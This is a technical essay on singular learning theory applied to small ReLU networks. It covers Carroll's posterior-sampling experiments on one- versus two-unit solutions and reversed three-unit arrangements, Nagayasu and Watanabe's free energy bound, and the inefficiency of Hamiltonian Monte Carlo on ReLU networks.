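To compare samples, Carroll removed the rescaling freedom by computing an effective weight |q|w for each unit. A sample counts as a two-unit solution if both effective weights have length close to 1, and as a one-unit solution if one has length close to 0 and the other close to 2.

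The one-unit solutions overtook the two-unit solutions in posterior mass at θ ≈ 1.26, before π/2. At that angle each weight vector is about 18 degrees from the vertical, so no one-unit network matches the true function exactly. At θ = π/2, where both kinds of solution are exact, the two-unit solutions had almost no posterior mass.

The grouping explains part of that last result. Merged units can split the output as 0.5 and 1.5 just as well as 1 and 1, but only the even split counts as a two-unit solution. The one-unit group also misses some samples, because a unit that is off everywhere typically has an effective weight of length around 0.4, which counts as close to zero only if the band is wide enough. Carroll notes that the fixed bands are imperfect and leave more samples unclassified at intermediate angles.

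### Predicting the angle

A one-unit network has 5 parameters and a two-unit network has 9. Carroll uses half of each count as a stand-in for the learning coefficient, which gives 5/2 and 9/2. The difference explains why the posterior favors one unit at an angle of π/2. Combined with the loss of the best one-unit network, it also predicts the angle at which the posterior switches between one unit and two.

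The best one-unit network differs from the truth mainly in a wedge between the two boundaries. When the angle φ = π/2 − θ is small, the width of the wedge and the error inside it are both proportional to φ, so the loss is roughly proportional to φ³. At θ = 1.26 with noise variance one, fitting the single unit numerically gives an excess loss of about 0.0008 per observation. At other noise levels, the posterior depends on n/σ², the sample size divided by the noise variance.

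Ignoring constants, the posterior favors the one-unit network when its excess loss times n/σ² is below 2 log(n/σ²). The 2 becomes 3/2 after accounting for rescaling, which leaves one free direction per active unit. This lowers λ from 9/2 to 7/2 for two distinct units, and from 5/2 to 2 for one active unit with the other off.

| n/σ² | Predicted angle, counts of 9 and 5 | Predicted angle, λ of 7/2 and 2 |
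|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| 25,000 | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| 100,000 | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The parameter count matches the observed angle if n/σ² is about 25,000, for example with 1,000 observations and a noise standard deviation of 0.2. The corrected coefficients match it if n/σ² is about 18,000.

The angle is a weak test of either count. The loss rises so steeply with φ that a tenfold change in n/σ² moves the predicted angle by only about a quarter of a radian, and the choice between the two counts moves it by 0.05 or less. For the same reason, sampling noise has little effect on the angle. When n/σ² is 25,000, a dataset one standard deviation from the average moves the crossing by about 0.04 radians. Holding θ at 1.26 and increasing n would test the coefficients better, because the predicted crossings at 18,000 and 25,000 are further apart in relative terms.

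The experiment confirms that the posterior can favour a simpler network that does not contain the truth. Its transition runs opposite to the usual one, in which more data moves the posterior towards two units. Rotating the true weights together at fixed n moves it towards one unit, because the second unit then reduces the loss by less.

### A bound that needs no derivatives

ReLU has a corner at zero, so the log-likelihood is not analytic and Watanabe's theorem does not apply. Carroll therefore considers the learning coefficient ill-defined for these networks. We can still compute a volume exponent in small cases, as with the squares in the toy model of superposition, but the theorem does not guarantee that this exponent governs the free energy of an actual dataset.

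Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, prove a weaker statement that avoids the problem. Suppose a ReLU network generates the data, and the model is another ReLU network with at least as many layers and enough units in each. Then the free energy, averaged over datasets, satisfies

E[Fₙ] ≤ nS + λ_ReLU log n + C

where S is the entropy of the true distribution and C is a constant. If the inputs are bounded, λ_ReLU is half the number of weights and biases in the true network, however large the model is. This is the source of the counts of 5 and 9.

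The marginal likelihood is an integral of positive quantities, so leaving out part of the parameter space can only make the integral smaller and the free energy larger. For the proof, it is therefore enough to find one set of good parameters and measure its volume.

Nagayasu and Watanabe build this set in three steps:

1. They let the weights and biases that copy the true network vary by up to about 1/√n from their true values.
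2. They give spare units negative incoming weights and biases. These units receive only nonnegative numbers from the layer below, so they stay off, and their weights can vary over a fixed range that does not shrink with n.
3. They make any surplus layers pass the signal on with positive weights and biases. ReLU then acts as a linear function, and the last layer undoes the combined effect.

The following argument uses no derivatives. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the output of any network in the set differs from the true network's output by at most a constant times 1/√n. The excess loss is then at most a constant times 1/n. The volume of the set shrinks like n^(−λ_ReLU), since each weight or bias copied from the true network contributes a factor of 1/√n.

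Units in the first hidden layer need separate treatment because their inputs can be negative. If the inputs are bounded, a sufficiently negative bias keeps a unit off. If they are unbounded, the unit is on for some inputs, and its outgoing weights must be small. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, unbounded inputs add 1/2 to λ_ReLU for each spare unit. Carroll's inputs are bounded, so this addition does not apply.

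The theorem, together with the free energy of the merged networks, supports Carroll's result at θ = π/2. The truth then needs 5 parameters, so the free energy of the two-unit network is at most 5/2 log n plus terms that are the same for every solution. The merged networks alone would have a free energy of 8/3 log n plus the same terms, so their share of the posterior must shrink at least as fast as n^(−1/6) as n grows. The bound alone could not establish this because it does not show where the posterior mass lies.

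The theorem does not establish the crossing at 1.26, because upper bounds on two free energies do not determine which is smaller. It also assumes that the network can represent the true function exactly, which a one-unit network cannot do at any angle below π/2. Nagayasu and Watanabe extend the result to approximate representations, but only when the error shrinks faster than 1/n. At the crossing, n times the error is as large as the whole complexity penalty, so the extension does not apply.

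The same proof might work for a phase with a fixed excess loss if the loss rose quadratically around its best point. The loss does rise this way for the one-unit network at 1.26, so the heuristic is reasonable there. But without a matching lower bound, the agreement between theory and simulation is supported by direct volume counts, not by the theorem.

### Two arrangements of three units

Carroll's other experiment compares solutions with the same number of active units. The true network has three units with output weights of 1 and biases of −1/3. Their weight vectors are (1/2, √3/2), (−ϑ, 0) and (1/2, −√3/2), where ϑ runs from 1 to 3.

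At ϑ = 1 the three vectors have equal length and point 120 degrees apart, so they sum to zero, which makes reversal possible. The three boundaries form a triangle around the origin. In the original arrangement, all three units are off inside the triangle, so the function is zero there. In the reversed arrangement, all three units are on inside the triangle, their slopes cancel, and adding the constant c = −1 makes the function zero there too.

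Both arrangements reproduce the truth exactly. The original one had more posterior mass at ϑ = 1 and at every larger value, so there was no first-order transition. The reversed arrangement's mass disappeared at around ϑ = 2, which Carroll classifies as a second-order transition.

The two solutions have the same loss at ϑ = 1, so the loss cannot explain the preference. Carroll speculates that they also have the same complexity and differ in lower-order terms. A parameter count supports this. The network has 13 parameters. Rescaling leaves one direction free for each of the three units, and the data constrain the other ten in both solutions. Hence λ = 5 for both, and the posterior odds approach a constant as the amount of data grows.

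That constant has two parts. The prior on c contributes a factor of e^(1/2) ≈ 1.6 in favour of the original arrangement, because c is 0 there and −1 in the reversed one, while all other parameters have the same absolute values in both. The other part is the volume around each solution, which depends on how sharply the loss rises.

Carroll studied the volume effect in a simpler network with one input, where

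ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 = ReLU(−x + 1) + ReLU(x + 1)

Between −1 and 1, both units are off on the left, while on the right both are on and their slopes cancel. Carroll found that the error in this inner region strongly affects which form has the higher posterior probability, and that a wider range of inputs reduces the relative importance of that error.

The curvature of the loss gives the size of the effect. If the inputs are uniform between −a and a, the volume around the cancelling form, relative to the other, is

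1 / √(1 + 16/(a − 1)³)

| Range of inputs | Volume of the cancelling form, relative to the other |
|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 0.24 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.58 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.89 |

In the cancelling form, a small error in either slope changes the function in the middle as well as on one side, so the data constrain the slopes more tightly. When the inputs span a wide range, observations far from the centre already determine the slopes, and those in the middle add little. The ratio does not depend on n.

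The prior on c can outweigh the effect of volume. In this example c is 2 for the first form and 0 for the second, so a standard normal prior on c favours the second, cancelling form by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. With inputs from −2 to 2, the cancelling form would then hold almost twice as much mass as the first. Constants like these can favour either form, so this example is weak evidence about reversed solutions in general.

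With two inputs, each reversed unit is active over about two thirds of the square, compared with one third for each original unit. The volume effect probably works in the same direction as with one input, which would agree with Carroll's samples.

For ϑ above 1, the weights no longer balance, and reversal leaves a linear term (1 − ϑ)x₁. Three reversed units can absorb most of this term if each supplies half of the missing slope, because exactly two of them are on over most of the square. For ϑ slightly above 1, this adjustment removes about 96 per cent of the squared mismatch and leaves an excess loss of at most 0.006(ϑ − 1)² per observation with unit noise. The reversed arrangement should therefore lose its posterior mass gradually, over a range of ϑ that narrows like 1/√n.

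This weakens the case for calling the disappearance at ϑ ≈ 2 a second-order transition, which would require the solution itself to vanish. A solution that still exists but has a somewhat higher loss also stops producing samples once n is large enough. Carroll attributes the absence of samples to the loss being too high, which fits this simpler explanation. Carroll's definition of the phases could also contribute. It limits the reversed region to small discs around the weights that are optimal at ϑ = 1, but the best reversed weights move away from them by about (ϑ − 1)/2. At ϑ = 2 that is half the length of a weight vector, so samples near the best reversed solution may no longer have been counted as reversed.

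### The prior and the sampler

Carroll repeated the rotation experiment with a wider prior, because a standard normal prior is centred on zero and might favour networks with a spare unit of zero weight. The preference for one unit remained.

The preference for one active unit over two identical ones comes from volume. A spare unit is off across a region holding 11 per cent of its prior probability, while a needed unit is confined to a small region. The prior density at the best parameters does not favour either arrangement. Each unit can be rescaled, without changing its output, to the split between input and output weights with the highest prior density. At that split, the sum of its squared parameters is twice the length of the vector (qw, qb), so one unit with twice the output has the same sum of squares as two identical units.

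Widening the prior should strengthen this effect. When the prior is already wide, doubling its standard deviation reduces the relative probability of a second needed unit by a factor of about four, because more of the prior covers functions that do not fit. The crossing in the rotation experiment should then move to a smaller angle.

Carroll could not measure such shifts because the Markov chains became unstable under the wider priors and some produced samples with very high loss. A possible cause is that a unit that is off everywhere gets no gradient from the data, so only the prior moves its weights, and a wide prior moves them back towards the square slowly.

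ReLU also makes this kind of sampling less efficient under any prior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the family that includes NUTS, treats the parameters as a moving particle and follows its path in steps of length ε. Dinh, Ho and Nguyen (2024), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient*, prove that the standard version still samples from the correct distribution. But when a step switches a unit on or off for some observation, the error in the simulated energy is of order ε instead of the usual ε³, so the sampler rejects more of its proposed moves.

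Sampling takes more computation because smaller steps are needed to avoid rejections, and the computation grows faster with the number of parameters d than it does for smooth networks. Dinh and colleagues find that the step size should shrink like d^(−1/2), compared with d^(−1/4) for smooth models, and that the best acceptance rate is about 0.45 instead of 0.65. Their experiments on synthetic and real data confirmed the loss of efficiency.

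In a two-unit network, each observation adds two surfaces in parameter space where a unit switches on or off, so a sampling trajectory crosses many of them even though the network has only nine parameters. Carroll's 80,000 samples per angle therefore contain fewer effectively independent draws than the same number from a smooth model would. This matters most for the three-unit experiment, where the estimated shares of two separate solutions depend on how often the chains move between them.
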